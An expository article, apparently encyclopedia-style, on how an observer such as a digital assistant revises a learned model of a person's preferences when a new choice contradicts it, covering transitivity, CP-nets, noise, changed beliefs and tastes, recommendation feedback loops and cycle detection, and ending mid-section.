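# Revising a learned model of a person's preferences when new evidence contradicts it

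## What a learned preference model contains

Preference revision is the correction of a model of a person's preferences when new evidence contradicts it. The model belongs to an observer, such as a recommendation program, an opponent in a board game, a digital assistant, or a friend ordering drinks. The observer can't see preferences directly, so it records comparisons, such as "tea above coffee", from what the person says and chooses, and infers further comparisons from those. The inferred comparisons make the model useful because they cover choices the observer has not yet seen the person make. But when a new choice contradicts an inferred comparison, it is hard to tell which recorded comparison is wrong.

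The subject combines two older fields, preference logic and belief revision. Preference logic studies the formal properties of rankings. Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright developed its first complete systems, in 1957 and 1963 respectively. Belief revision studies how to change a body of beliefs when a new belief conflicts with it. Its standard framework, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

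### Direct and derived comparisons

A person strictly prefers a to b, written a ≻ b, when they rank a above b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes asymmetry in the meaning of the term, so someone who ranks a above b does not also rank b above a. It follows that nothing ranks above itself, which is called irreflexivity. Most models also assume transitivity, which means that if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c.

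Suppose an assistant has seen a person choose tea over coffee five times and coffee over juice twice, but has never seen them choose between tea and juice. It derives tea ≻ juice by transitivity.

| Comparison | Status | Observations behind it |
|---|---|---|
| tea ≻ coffee | direct | 5 |
| coffee ≻ juice | direct | 2 |
| tea ≻ juice | derived | none of its own |

Then, once, the person takes juice over tea.

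In a graph of the model, each drink is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the higher-ranked drink to the lower one. The assistant's graph is tea → coffee → juice. The arrows from tea to coffee and from coffee to juice are direct comparisons, which the assistant entered because some evidence supports them. Tea ≻ juice is a derived comparison, which is in the model only because a path of arrows leads from tea to juice. The transitive closure is the set of direct comparisons plus all comparisons that follow from them by transitivity. It includes every pair of drinks with a path from one to the other.

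The number of derived comparisons grows quickly. Ten drinks in a single chain need nine direct comparisons, but the closure contains 45, so 36 have not been observed directly. The relation also doesn't include the number of choices behind each arrow, so an arrow based on five choices looks the same as an arrow based on one unless the observer records the counts separately.

Suppose the assistant interprets the new choice as juice ≻ tea, which may or may not be justified, and adds that arrow to the graph. The graph now contains the cycle tea → coffee → juice → tea, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point. By transitivity, this cycle implies tea ≻ tea, which irreflexivity forbids.

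A model can also be incomplete. If water is on the menu but the assistant has never seen the person take it or turn it down, no arrow connects water to any other option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some have exactly one resolution, which more observation or reflection would reveal. Others could be resolved in several ways, and some cannot be resolved at all, as when someone cannot rank the loss of the pyramids against the extinction of the giant panda. An observer usually hopes the person has a ranking and has not yet shown it, but the three kinds look alike from the outside.

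A gap differs from indifference, written a ∼ b, which is a definite judgement that two things are equally good. If a person is indifferent between water and tea and ranks tea above coffee, full transitivity implies that water ranks above coffee. If there is a gap between water and tea instead, ranking tea above coffee implies nothing about how water compares with coffee.

### Options with several features

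Drinks are simple items, but a flight or a dinner is a bundle of features, and the number of possible bundles grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible outcomes and more than half a million pairs to compare, which is too many to observe or ask a person about.

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) proposed a compact way to write such preferences down. A CP-net (conditional preference network) has a variable for each feature. A variable's parents are the other variables whose values can change what the person wants from it. Each variable also has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the variable's own values. These rankings hold "all else being equal", meaning that they compare only outcomes that agree on every other feature.

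Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, illustrate this with a woman who flies from Paris to Hong Kong. She would rather travel by day than overnight. She prefers a stop if she flies by day and a nonstop flight if she travels overnight.

| Variable | Parent | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | none | always | day ≻ night |
| Stops | Time | day flight | stop ≻ nonstop |
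| Stops | Time | night flight | nonstop ≻ stop |

These rows produce arrows of the same kind as the arrows between drinks. The row for Time gives two: a day flight with a stop ranks above a night flight with a stop, and a nonstop day flight ranks above a nonstop night flight. The rows for Stops give one each. Chaining them yields a complete ranking of the four flights:

day with stop ≻ day nonstop ≻ night nonstop ≻ night with stop

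So three rows of a table settle six pairs. A CP-net also has its own dependency graph, in which the arrow from Time to Stops means "matters for", whereas a preference arrow connects two outcomes and means "ranks above". No ranking can satisfy a cycle of strict preferences, but a cycle in the dependency graph may or may not rule out a ranking, depending on the tables. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if the dependency graph has no cycle, at least one ranking of the outcomes satisfies the whole net.

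### Does counting violations give the right order?

The 2015 paper by Cadilhac and colleagues produces the same order of flights with a different method, which ranks the outcomes of a CP-net by two principles. First, an outcome ranks lower the more preference statements it violates. Ties are then broken by treating a violated statement about a parent variable as worse than a violated statement about a variable that depends on it. The day flight with a stop violates no statements, so it ranks first, and the night flight with a stop violates two, so it ranks last. The other two flights violate one each, but the nonstop night flight ranks lower because it violates the statement about Time, the parent variable.

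Boutilier and colleagues define the original semantics without counting. A ranking satisfies a net if it obeys every row, all else being equal, and the net entails o ≻ o′ only if o ranks above o′ in every ranking that satisfies the net. For nets without dependency cycles, they prove that the net entails o ≻ o′ exactly when o′ can be turned into o by changing one feature at a time, with each change an improvement according to the tables. Parents outrank children under this definition because of the "all else equal" reading, so the secondary principle has a basis there. The primary principle does not, and the two accounts differ in two ways.

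Sometimes counting gives an answer where the original semantics gives none. One of Boutilier and colleagues' own examples is a dinner. The diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Compare two dinners:

- fish, vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only the preference about the main course
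- meat, vegetable soup and white wine, which violates the preferences about soup and wine

Counting violations ranks the fish dinner first, because it has one and the other dinner has two. The original semantics does not rank the two dinners, because no sequence of single improvements leads from either dinner to the other. The main course has priority over the soup and over the wine individually, but the net does not specify whether it outweighs both together.

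The counting principle can also reverse a stated preference, which is worse. This happens in the travel example if flights have a third feature, a meal, which the traveller wants by day but would rather not have at night. A day flight and a night flight that are both nonstop and without a meal differ only in Time, so the row day ≻ night applies directly and the day flight ranks higher. But the day flight violates two statements, because by day she prefers a stop and a meal, while the night flight violates only one. The counting principle therefore ranks the night flight higher, contradicting the row day ≻ night.

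The original travel example could not have exposed this failure. With two-valued features, improving one variable removes one violation and creates at most one new violation for each of that variable's children. Time has only one child in that example, so the count can at worst tie, and the secondary principle then breaks the tie correctly. When a variable has two children, improving it can create two violations while removing only one, and the method can fail.

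The 2015 paper also mentions, apparently as equivalent, a different procedure that goes through the variables from parents to children, gives each its best available value, removes the resulting outcome from the pool, and repeats. Its rankings don't contradict the net. In the flight example, it ranks all day flights above all night flights, which is one of the rankings that satisfy the extended net. But it also orders some pairs that the net leaves open. For example, it puts the meat dinner above the fish dinner, while counting does the opposite.

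Suppose an observer watches the diner pick the meat dinner over the fish dinner. Under the original semantics, this choice adds new information that fits the model, but under the counting principle it contradicts the model, and the observer would start deleting preferences that the diner still has. To decide whether a choice conflicts with a CP-net, the observer should use only what the net entails. Finding the best outcome takes time linear in the number of variables, but *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that testing whether a net entails a given comparison is NP-hard even for nets without dependency cycles, so a fast general method for this test is unlikely to exist.

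### Writing down what is not yet known

A full CP-net has an entry in every row of every table, but an observer rarely has enough evidence to fill them all. Someone who says "I want to go to the mall to eat something" reveals that they prefer going to the mall when they want to eat, but not whether they prefer it when they don't. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2011), in *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue*, use this remark to motivate partial descriptions of CP-nets. A partial description lists entries that the true net must contain. Many complete nets may fit it, so a comparison follows from the description only if it holds in all of them.

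The observer might have learned that the traveller prefers day flights to night flights and likes a stop by day, but not whether she likes a stop at night. Four of the six pairs of flights would still be settled. The day flight with a stop ranks above the other three, and the nonstop day flight ranks above the nonstop night flight. The two night flights are incomparable, and so are the nonstop day flight and the night flight with a stop. Learning the missing row would settle both pairs.

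To predict a choice from an incomplete model, Cadilhac and colleagues fill the missing entries with indifference. For the missing row about night flights this does no harm. It can go badly wrong when the gap is in a parent variable. Say the observer knows both rows about stops and nothing about day against night, and fills the gap with day ∼ night. All else being equal, the traveller is then indifferent between a day and a night flight with a stop, and also between the two nonstop flights. The result is

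day with stop ≻ day nonstop ∼ night nonstop ≻ night with stop ∼ day with stop

which has come back to where it began and has strict preferences in it. No ranking satisfies this. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with the same structure, along with a condition that rules the problem out: indifference between two values is safe if the preferences over the child variables are the same under both. The traveller fails that condition, and she has done nothing contradictory. The observer produced the inconsistency alone, by treating a gap as a judgement.

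### From conversation to observed behaviour

In the 2011 paper, Cadilhac and colleagues wrote rules that turn each move in a dialogue into a change to a partial CP-net. They worked with 20 dialogues from the Verbmobil corpus, a collection of spontaneous conversations in which people arrange meetings. About a tenth of the moves in the corpus revise or correct an earlier preference. In one exchange, a speaker proposes Thursday at one, and the other person says that this suits them. The first speaker then notices that an existing appointment ends at 2:30, not 12:30, and withdraws Thursday. The rule for corrections replaces the old preference with the new one.

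Three untrained annotators judged three further dialogues to test the rules. For corrections, the rules agreed with the annotators on how preferences develop in 85.7% of cases, and the annotators agreed with each other in 81%. This is encouraging, but the test set had only 75 units of discourse, so it can have contained no more than a handful of corrections.

In 2015 the same four researchers wanted a method that could also use non-verbal evidence, such as choices, actions and reactions. Part of the motivation came from games such as *The Settlers of Catan*, in which players can offer each other an unlimited variety of trades. An observer cannot list every type of opponent in advance, so must build a model from what the opponent does. Their other standard example is a woman who tastes turmeric for the first time, in a soup, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to the fish she used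 to favour.

People mostly avoid contradicting themselves in conversation, and the 2011 correction rule relied on that. When the evidence comes from behaviour instead, the rule can leave a cycle in the preferences. Cadilhac and colleagues therefore required the model to be consistent after every update, and the update to retract no more than consistency requires. They took both requirements from earlier work on preference change by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

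### Why an inconsistent model predicts nothing

The argument for consistency is that an inconsistent preference relation entails every possible ordering, so any behaviour counts as optimal. In the drinks example, once the assistant has tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ juice and juice ≻ tea, it can chain these preferences to rank any drink above any other, and even above itself. The transitive closure therefore contains all nine ordered pairs. To predict what the person will choose between coffee and tea, the assistant can still derive tea ≻ coffee, but it can also derive coffee ≻ tea by way of juice.

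If the model contained only arrows, the cycle would affect only the drinks on it, and not water, which no arrow touches. But the language that Cadilhac and colleagues use to describe CP-nets includes ordinary propositional logic, in which everything follows from a contradiction. The cycle implies tea ≻ tea, which contradicts irreflexivity, so water ≻ tea and tea ≻ water both follow. A single cycle among three drinks therefore makes the assistant's whole model useless, including the preferences it had learned about flights.

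People arguably do have cyclic preferences sometimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from George Schumm, in which someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls are equally nice. They likewise prefer box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Each judgement is sensible, but together they form a cycle. The usual argument that a rational person should avoid cyclic preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector with such preferences will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better, so she will soon have her original stamp back and will keep paying. The argument works only if each swap stays worth some money to her no matter how much she has already paid, which a critic can deny.

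The observer does not have to win that argument. The demand for consistency applies to the model, and its purpose is prediction. If the person's preferences about tea, coffee and juice really are cyclic, any consistent ranking of the three will be wrong about at least one pair, but the best one is right about the other two. The full cycle, read with transitivity, gives no usable forecast for any of them. (Models that put weights on comparisons can tolerate a cycle and still make forecasts, because they do not draw every transitive conclusion.)

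Consistency is also easy to achieve if nothing else matters. The assistant could erase everything it knows about drinks, record only juice ≻ tea, and avoid any contradiction. But it would discard seven observations because of one, and it could no longer predict how the person will choose between coffee and tea. The requirement to retract as little as possible prevents this, and most of the difficulty of revision lies in meeting that requirement while staying consistent.

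## What an observed action says about a preference

In the drinks example, the person took juice when the model predicted tea. The assistant interprets this as a preference for juice over tea (juice ≻ tea). It has to decide whether that interpretation is right before it removes any existing preferences from the model. If the interpretation is wrong, the assistant will delete accurate preferences to make room for a false one.

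### What must be true for the choice to count

This interpretation assumes that tea was available. If the café had run out of tea, the person chose juice only over whatever else was left. If only water was left, the assistant learns juice ≻ water, which fits the model. If coffee was left too, it also learns juice ≻ coffee, which contradicts a different comparison supported by two observations. A mistake about the available options can therefore hide one contradiction and create another.

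For a choice to contradict the model, the person must also have known what the options were. Someone who thinks the kettle is broken will take juice even if they would rather have tea. Someone who picks up a glass of juice thinking it is iced tea is acting on the preference for tea that the assistant is about to delete. In both cases the person still prefers tea to juice, so the choice does not contradict the model.

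An action is also weaker evidence of a preference if the person took little care in choosing. A distracted person may take the nearest glass, and someone who has juice with breakfast every day may take it in the afternoon without considering the other drinks. Habit also weakens the older evidence. If the person settled on tea once and has ordered it ever since without thinking, the five choices of tea over coffee are closer to one piece of evidence than five. Finally, taking a drink is evidence of the person's own preference only if the drink is for them, and not for a child at the next table.

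The choice of juice over tea contradicts the model even if the person is indifferent between the two and picked at random, which a single choice cannot rule out. The model ranks coffee above juice, so if juice and tea are equally good, coffee must also rank above tea. But the model already contains tea ≻ coffee.

The earlier observations depend on the same assumptions. Suppose the café had no juice on the two occasions when the assistant recorded the person as choosing coffee over juice. Then coffee ≻ juice has no support, and without it no path leads from tea to juice. The new choice now fits the model, and the contradiction came from an error in the assistant's records, not a change in the person's preferences.

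### Expecting other people to be transitive

The contradiction arises only because the assistant derived tea ≻ juice, a comparison it had never observed. People seem to start making such inferences in infancy. In an experiment by Mou and colleagues (2014), 16-month-old infants watched someone repeatedly choose object A over B and then B over C. The infants looked longer, a standard sign of surprise, when the person then reached for C instead of A.

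In *Infants' selective imitation of a transitive agent and an intransitive agent*, Luo, Pattanakul and colleagues (2022) used the same set-up to find out what infants do after such a surprise. They tested 48 infants aged 16 months. A woman chose a red toy football over a yellow one three times, then the yellow one over a green one three times. One group then saw her choose red over green, which was transitive, and another saw her choose green over red, which was intransitive, as in the drinks example. Next she switched on a light box with her head, although her hands were free. Infants who had seen the transitive choices copied the odd head movement, while those who had seen the intransitive choices were more likely to use only their hands.

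Luo and colleagues conclude that the infants trusted the intransitive woman less as someone to learn from. She always reached to the same side and the transitive woman did not, which counts against the simpler explanation that infants attend more to whoever moves predictably. A third group makes the result harder to interpret, because it shows that infants can copy less even when the choices they see don't contradict each other. These infants saw consistent choices in a different order, with yellow over green first, and they also tended to use their hands. The researchers had predicted this because infants of that age apparently can't work out the ranking from that order.

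The evidence on younger infants is less clear. Robson and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment with eight- and nine-month-olds. Luo and colleagues report that its results were negative, but *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences* (Hu, Lucas and colleagues, 2015) cites it as a success. A study reported in Neuroscience News' *Infants Know What We Like Best* (2017) suggests that infants of eight and a half months consider how consistently someone chooses before attributing a preference to that person.

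Hu and colleagues' experiment concerns what "consistently" should mean. A puppet chose object A over C five times out of five, and object B over C seven times out of ten. When the researchers asked 31 preschoolers whether the puppet liked A or B more, 25 picked A, although the puppet had chosen B more times. The children went by the proportion of choices rather than the count. The assistant should therefore record how many times a person faced a choice as well as what they chose. Five choices of tea over coffee are stronger evidence of a preference for tea if the person faced that choice five times than if they faced it ten times.

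### Why actions contradict a model more often than words

In their work on dialogue, Cadilhac and colleagues could rely on speakers to avoid contradicting themselves, partly because listeners object to inconsistencies. Speakers who do change their minds usually mark it with words such as "oh wait" or "actually". People don't check their choices of drink for consistency in this way, and when someone reaches for the juice, they don't signal whether they have changed their mind.

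Speakers also tend to give their reasons. The speaker who withdrew Thursday in the Verbmobil dialogue mentioned another appointment, so the listener could tell that the speaker had nothing against Thursdays and might well accept the following one. An observer who saw only a cancelled calendar entry could not have told whether the speaker had another appointment or had come to dislike Thursdays. Similarly, a few words like "too hot for tea" would explain the choice of juice.

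Still, people's words aren't an accurate record of their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how answers depend on the question. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though the probabilities are identical, and the preferences they express vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. Speech has a narrower advantage, because people usually say when they have changed their minds and explain why.

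Facial expressions and posture might provide evidence about a preference that actions alone don't. *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* (Candon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such signals help a program predict what people prefer. Participants played two online games of *Space Invaders* alongside a computer-controlled co-player. In one game the co-player came over to help before clearing the enemies on its own side of the screen, and in the other it helped only afterwards. Software extracted the players' gaze, head movements and facial muscle activity from webcam recordings. Of 360 recruits, 194 provided usable data. Of these, 116 preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early helper and 28 had no preference.

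The program had to predict which of these three answers each player gave. Candon and colleagues scored it with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for perfect prediction. Always guessing the most popular answer scores 0.25. Four standard learning methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52 using only the players' survey answers about each game. Adding the non-verbal data raised three of them to between 0.54 and 0.56 and lowered the fourth from 0.50 to 0.47. The best score was 0.60, from a method that also had data about events in the game.

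These gains are small, and part of them may come from how the researchers compared the methods. They reported the best score for each type of input, but they had many more ways of preparing the facial data than the survey answers, so the facial data had more chances to score well by luck. The study also provides little evidence about contradictions, because it shows that faces may add something to what people report about a whole game, but not that a face reveals whether one particular choice was a slip. Expressions are also ambiguous. Candon and colleagues cite evidence that people smile at a robot's mistakes, and Hu and colleagues point out that a coworker who looks irritated while buying coffee is probably reacting to a bad morning, not to the coffee.

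### False beliefs and temptation

When an action comes without an explanation, an observer can try to infer the explanation along with the preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early program that does this. They argued that many human errors are systematic, whereas methods at the time usually assumed that people choose what is best for them apart from random errors. For example, if a person smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model that treats smoking as the preferred option will predict their behavior well but misjudge what they value.

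Their program takes as input a figure's route through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. It calculates how probable that route would be for each of many possible walkers, who differ in what they like, what they believe is open, how much random error they make and how strongly they favour immediate rewards. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out which walkers are most plausible.

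The taste for immediate rewards follows a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward at delay d is divided by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same person plans to wait. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

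One of the walkers, Alice, sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut store on the way. She prefers the café when she plans, but the donuts when they are a few steps away. Another walker, Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her detour could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. The program assigns a probability to each explanation.

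In one test, a walker goes to the donut store twice and the café once. Counting choices would suggest that the walker prefers donuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so an even split is possible and the result is weak evidence that people favour the café, but it does suggest that they don't simply count choices. In another test, people wrote their own explanations for Alice's or Beth's route, and they mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation.

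Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judgement, but the walkers were drawings, so they had no real preferences that could show who was right. The researchers call for other standards. Even with more data, an observer could not distinguish a person who likes tea and chooses well from a person who dislikes tea and reliably chooses badly, because the two behave exactly alike. To infer preferences and errors together, the observer has to assume something in advance about the kinds of errors people make.

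The person may have chosen juice out of temptation if it was within reach and the tea would have taken ten minutes to brew. Whether the assistant should then record juice ≻ tea depends on how it will use the model. It should expect juice whenever tea is slow to make if it is predicting what the person will grab next time, but it should keep ranking tea above juice if it is stocking the kitchen with what the person would want on reflection.

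### A preference with a missing condition

Sometimes the observer reads the choice correctly and the person hasn't changed, but the model lacks a variable. The woman who discovered turmeric is an example. An observer whose model has no entry for turmeric sees only that she used to choose fish and now chooses soup. With the extra variable, both choices fit:

| Condition | Preference |
|---|---|
| turmeric available | soup ≻ fish |
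| no turmeric | fish ≻ soup |

The second row keeps the old preference. The woman formed it in a world without turmeric, so her actions then could not have shown that it depended on turmeric's absence. Cadilhac and colleagues still count this as a change in her preferences, because she could not have had a view about an ingredient she had never heard of. An observer repairs the model in the same way whether the condition is new to the woman or only to the observer, and the repair keeps everything the model had right.

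The formal example doesn't quite match the story. The woman in the story likes turmeric in soup but not with fish, whereas the CP-net has her prefer turmeric "whatever the circumstances", which ranks fish with turmeric above fish without it. To match the story, her preference about turmeric would have to depend on the meal, and her preference about the meal also depends on turmeric, so the dependency graph would contain a cycle. A consistent ranking still exists in this case, but the tables would no longer determine whether she prefers soup with turmeric to plain fish, which is the comparison the story is about. The observer would have to record that preference separately.

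An observer could explain away every contradiction by adding a condition. If a person took tea on Monday and juice on Tuesday, perhaps they prefer tea on Mondays. Cadilhac and colleagues consider a general scheme of this sort, in which each preference holds only in its own unspecified context. No two preferences could then conflict, but the model would be useless for prediction unless the observer knew how the contexts relate to one another, and the researchers know of no plausible and efficient way to supply this knowledge. A condition is worth adding only if it specifies when the preference applies, as in "juice on hot days", which the assistant can check on the next hot day.

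### A changed belief about means

People also change their choices when they learn something about how to get what they want. Cadilhac and colleagues call a preference extrinsic if it depends on beliefs about what leads to what, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on any further consideration. Someone who eats fish instead of meat only to lower their cholesterol has an extrinsic preference for fish. If they learn that fish doesn't help, they lose this preference but still want lower cholesterol.

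Their main example is a shopping trip. You would rather go by car than by bus, and then you find out that all the car parks are full. They propose a rule for when such news reverses a preference. Let x be the goal, a the means you have preferred so far, a′ the alternative and e the new evidence. Normally, a′ ≻ a replaces a ≻ a′ if both of these hold:

- P(x | a′, e) > P(x | e), meaning that a′ makes the goal more likely
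- u(x ∧ a′) · P(x ∧ a′ | e) > u(x ∧ a) · P(x ∧ a | e), meaning that reaching the goal by a′ now has the higher expected utility, which is its value multiplied by its probability

The paper gives no numbers, so suppose a successful trip is worth 10 by car and 6 by bus, and that you are equally likely to take either.

| | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a successful trip | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of success, car parks open | 0.95 | 0.90 |
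| Expected utility, car parks open | 10 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 4.75 | 6 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 2.70 |
| Chance of success, car parks full | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Expected utility, car parks full | 10 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.00 | 6 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 2.70 |

The bus becomes a better option than the car once the car parks are full. The first condition also holds, because the bus gives a 90% chance of success, compared with 55% overall. The rule therefore replaces car ≻ bus with bus ≻ car.

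The factor of 0.5 shows a weakness in the rule. P(x ∧ a | e) is the probability that you take the car and also succeed, so it depends on how often you drive. If you drive 95% of the time, the car scores 10 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 1.90 and the bus 6 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.27. By this calculation, a habitual driver should keep driving even though the car parks are full. The problem disappears if the rule uses the chance of success given each action, as the paper's general description of expected utility does. The car then scores 2.0 and the bus 5.4, however often you drive.

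A second difficulty is that an observer cannot tell from a CP-net whether the preference will reverse. With these chances of success, it reverses only if a trip by car is worth less than 4.5 times as much as a trip by bus. A shopper who values the car more than that can keep the old preference. A CP-net records only that the car ranks higher, not by how much, so it fits any ratio above one. Cadilhac and colleagues accept this and say that the rule holds "normally".

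An observer may do better to leave the preference unchanged, since the car parks will be empty again tomorrow. The same paper offers another mechanism that suits this case. The observer keeps the ranking, leaves out every outcome that the person considers too improbable, and predicts the highest-ranked of the rest. If the person thinks the tea has run out, the assistant keeps tea ≻ juice and still predicts juice. This approach requires some knowledge of the person's beliefs, but one day's news can't damage what the model has learned over months.

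### A changed taste

Preferences can also change when beliefs don't. In Cadilhac and colleagues' smoking example, a woman at first prefers to smoke and also prefers a peaceful life, although she believes that smoking will lead her friends to nag her. She then decides that peace matters more, so she prefers not to smoke if that keeps the peace, but would still rather smoke if the peace is already lost. After months without smoking, she comes to find it unpleasant and prefers not to smoke in any circumstances, though no discovery or new belief caused this last change.

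These stages are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose an observer sees her refuse a cigarette. The model predicts this at the second and third stages, but the refusal is also compatible with the first, where the model describes her as a keen smoker. At that stage, she would most like to smoke in peace but believes she can't, and the model doesn't rank smoking with nagging against peace without smoking. An observer who records a general dislike of smoking has therefore gone far beyond the evidence.

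An observer can distinguish the second stage from the third only when her friends are nagging her anyway. If she smokes then, she had given up cigarettes to keep the peace. If she still refuses, her taste has changed. Observing more quiet evenings would not help.

### When the system causes the change

An observer that also makes suggestions can affect the preferences it is trying to learn. Kanwal and Tran argue that research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, mostly treats preferences as fixed targets even though the systems help form them. They illustrate this with a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over a weekend of YouTube recommendations. They also review experiments on how choosing affects liking. After a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain.

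Suppose the assistant has listed juice first on the menu for a month. The person may have chosen juice only because it was at the top, so the choice would be little evidence of their ranking. Or they may have tried it for that reason and come to like it, so that juice ≻ tea is now true partly because of the assistant. Treating the choice as ordinary evidence in either case creates a loop. The assistant records juice ≻ tea, recommends more juice, sees the person drink more juice, and becomes more confident without having learned anything independent of its own suggestions.

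The assistant can break the loop by varying the order of the menu, or by giving more attention to choices the person makes without it. This would show whether its suggestions affect the person's choices, but not whether a preference it helped create should be included in the model. Kanwal and Tran propose including such a preference only if the person endorses the change on reflection. This test would admit a taste for juice that the person is glad to have acquired, but not a habit they regret.

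### How much of the change is noise?

People also give different answers to the same question for no lasting reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with choices most people would take seriously. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

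When participants were given the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients.

These rates put the single glass of juice in perspective. The assistant has seen eight choices, one of which is out of line. If a person with fixed preferences departed from them at random 6% of the time, eight choices would include at least one stray with a probability of 39%. At 20%, the probability would be 83%. Choosing a drink is not much like allocating a kidney, so the true rate may be quite different, but one odd choice is what an observer should expect from many people who haven't changed at all. (Numerical models of noisy choice build an error rate of this kind into the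 preferences themselves.)

To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.12. They then split the participants at the median on both measures:

| | Steady model | Shifting model |
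|---|---|---|
| Steady answers to repeated comparisons | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers to repeated comparisons | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unsteady answers and a steady model seem to have had fixed preferences but given noisy answers. The 49 with steady answers and a shifting model look more like people whose views were developing, and they relied on fewer features over time. The largest group was unsteady on both measures. The method has trouble distinguishing noise from real change in this group, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary from session to session even if the person's preferences don't.

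A later test gives better evidence of change. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's answers from one session and checked how well it predicted their answers in later sessions. For people who were unsteady on both measures, errors increased with distance from the training session in three out of four tests. Constant noise would make predictions equally bad at any distance, so the increase suggests that something was changing, though it could have been growing tiredness. Similarly, people who came to use fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have stopped reading the rest. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers should also collect people's reasons.

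### Telling the explanations apart

Since a single choice fits all of these explanations, the assistant needs to look at situations in which they lead to different behaviour.

| Explanation | In the drinks example | What the assistant could look for | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken inference | The person thought the tea had run out | Tea again, once they know it is there | None |
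| Slip or noise | They picked up the nearest glass | No repeat when the same choice comes up | One stray choice to record |
| Missing condition | It was a hot afternoon | Juice on hot days, tea on cool ones | Add temperature as a condition |
| Changed belief about means | They want to sleep well and have read that tea keeps people awake | Tea again if it is decaffeinated | Keep the goal and update the belief |
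| Changed taste | They have gone off tea | Juice in all these situations | Enter juice ≻ tea |
| Change caused by the system | Juice was first on the menu for a month | Less juice when the menu order varies | Enter juice ≻ tea only if the person endorses it |

The quickest test is usually to ask, "Would you normally have had tea?" The answer is likely to include the reason. But people tire of questions, as Candon and colleagues note, so the assistant should ask only when the answer would change what it does. When little depends on the drink, the assistant can wait for the next few orders.

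If the person keeps choosing juice when tea is in plain view, whatever the weather or menu order, circumstances no longer explain the choice. The assistant then has to accept juice ≻ tea, even though its other comparisons still imply the opposite.

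## Finding the conflict, and why deleting one comparison fails

The assistant now accepts that the person prefers juice to tea. Before adding juice ≻ tea, it has to check whether the rest of the model rules this preference out. It can use the graph to check, because a new preference c ≻ a conflicts with the model exactly when the graph already has a path of arrows from a to c.

If there is such a path, the new arrow from c to a closes it into a cycle. Conversely, if adding the arrow creates a cycle in a graph that had none, the cycle must use the new arrow, and the rest of the cycle is a path from a to c. In the drinks example, that path is tea → coffee → juice.

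### Searching for a path

To look for a path, the assistant starts at tea and marks every drink that an arrow from tea reaches directly. It does the same from each newly marked drink, and stops when it marks juice or runs out of new drinks. It never starts from the same drink twice, so it follows each arrow at most once, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of drinks plus arrows. A chain of 1,000 drinks has 999 arrows, so a test takes about 2,000 steps at most.

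The observer could instead compute the transitive closure once and look up each new preference in it. Cadilhac and colleagues base their consistency test on the closure, which they note can be computed in time that grows as a small power of the number of options. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n options, or a billion for 1,000. This is worthwhile if the observer tests many preferences between changes to the model. But the closure records only that a path exists, and the observer also needs to know which arrows form it.

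A search can recover one path by recording which drink led to which. Listing every path may be infeasible. For example, a graph that splits in two and rejoins ten times in a row has 40 arrows but 1,024 paths. The observer can find every arrow on these paths without listing them. It searches forwards from tea and backwards from juice, then keeps each arrow that starts at a drink the forward search reached and ends at a drink the backward search reached.

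If the model also records indifference, the search follows each a ∼ b in both directions. A path from tea to juice rules out juice ≻ tea even if every step is an indifference, because the drinks would then be equally good.

### When adding is safe

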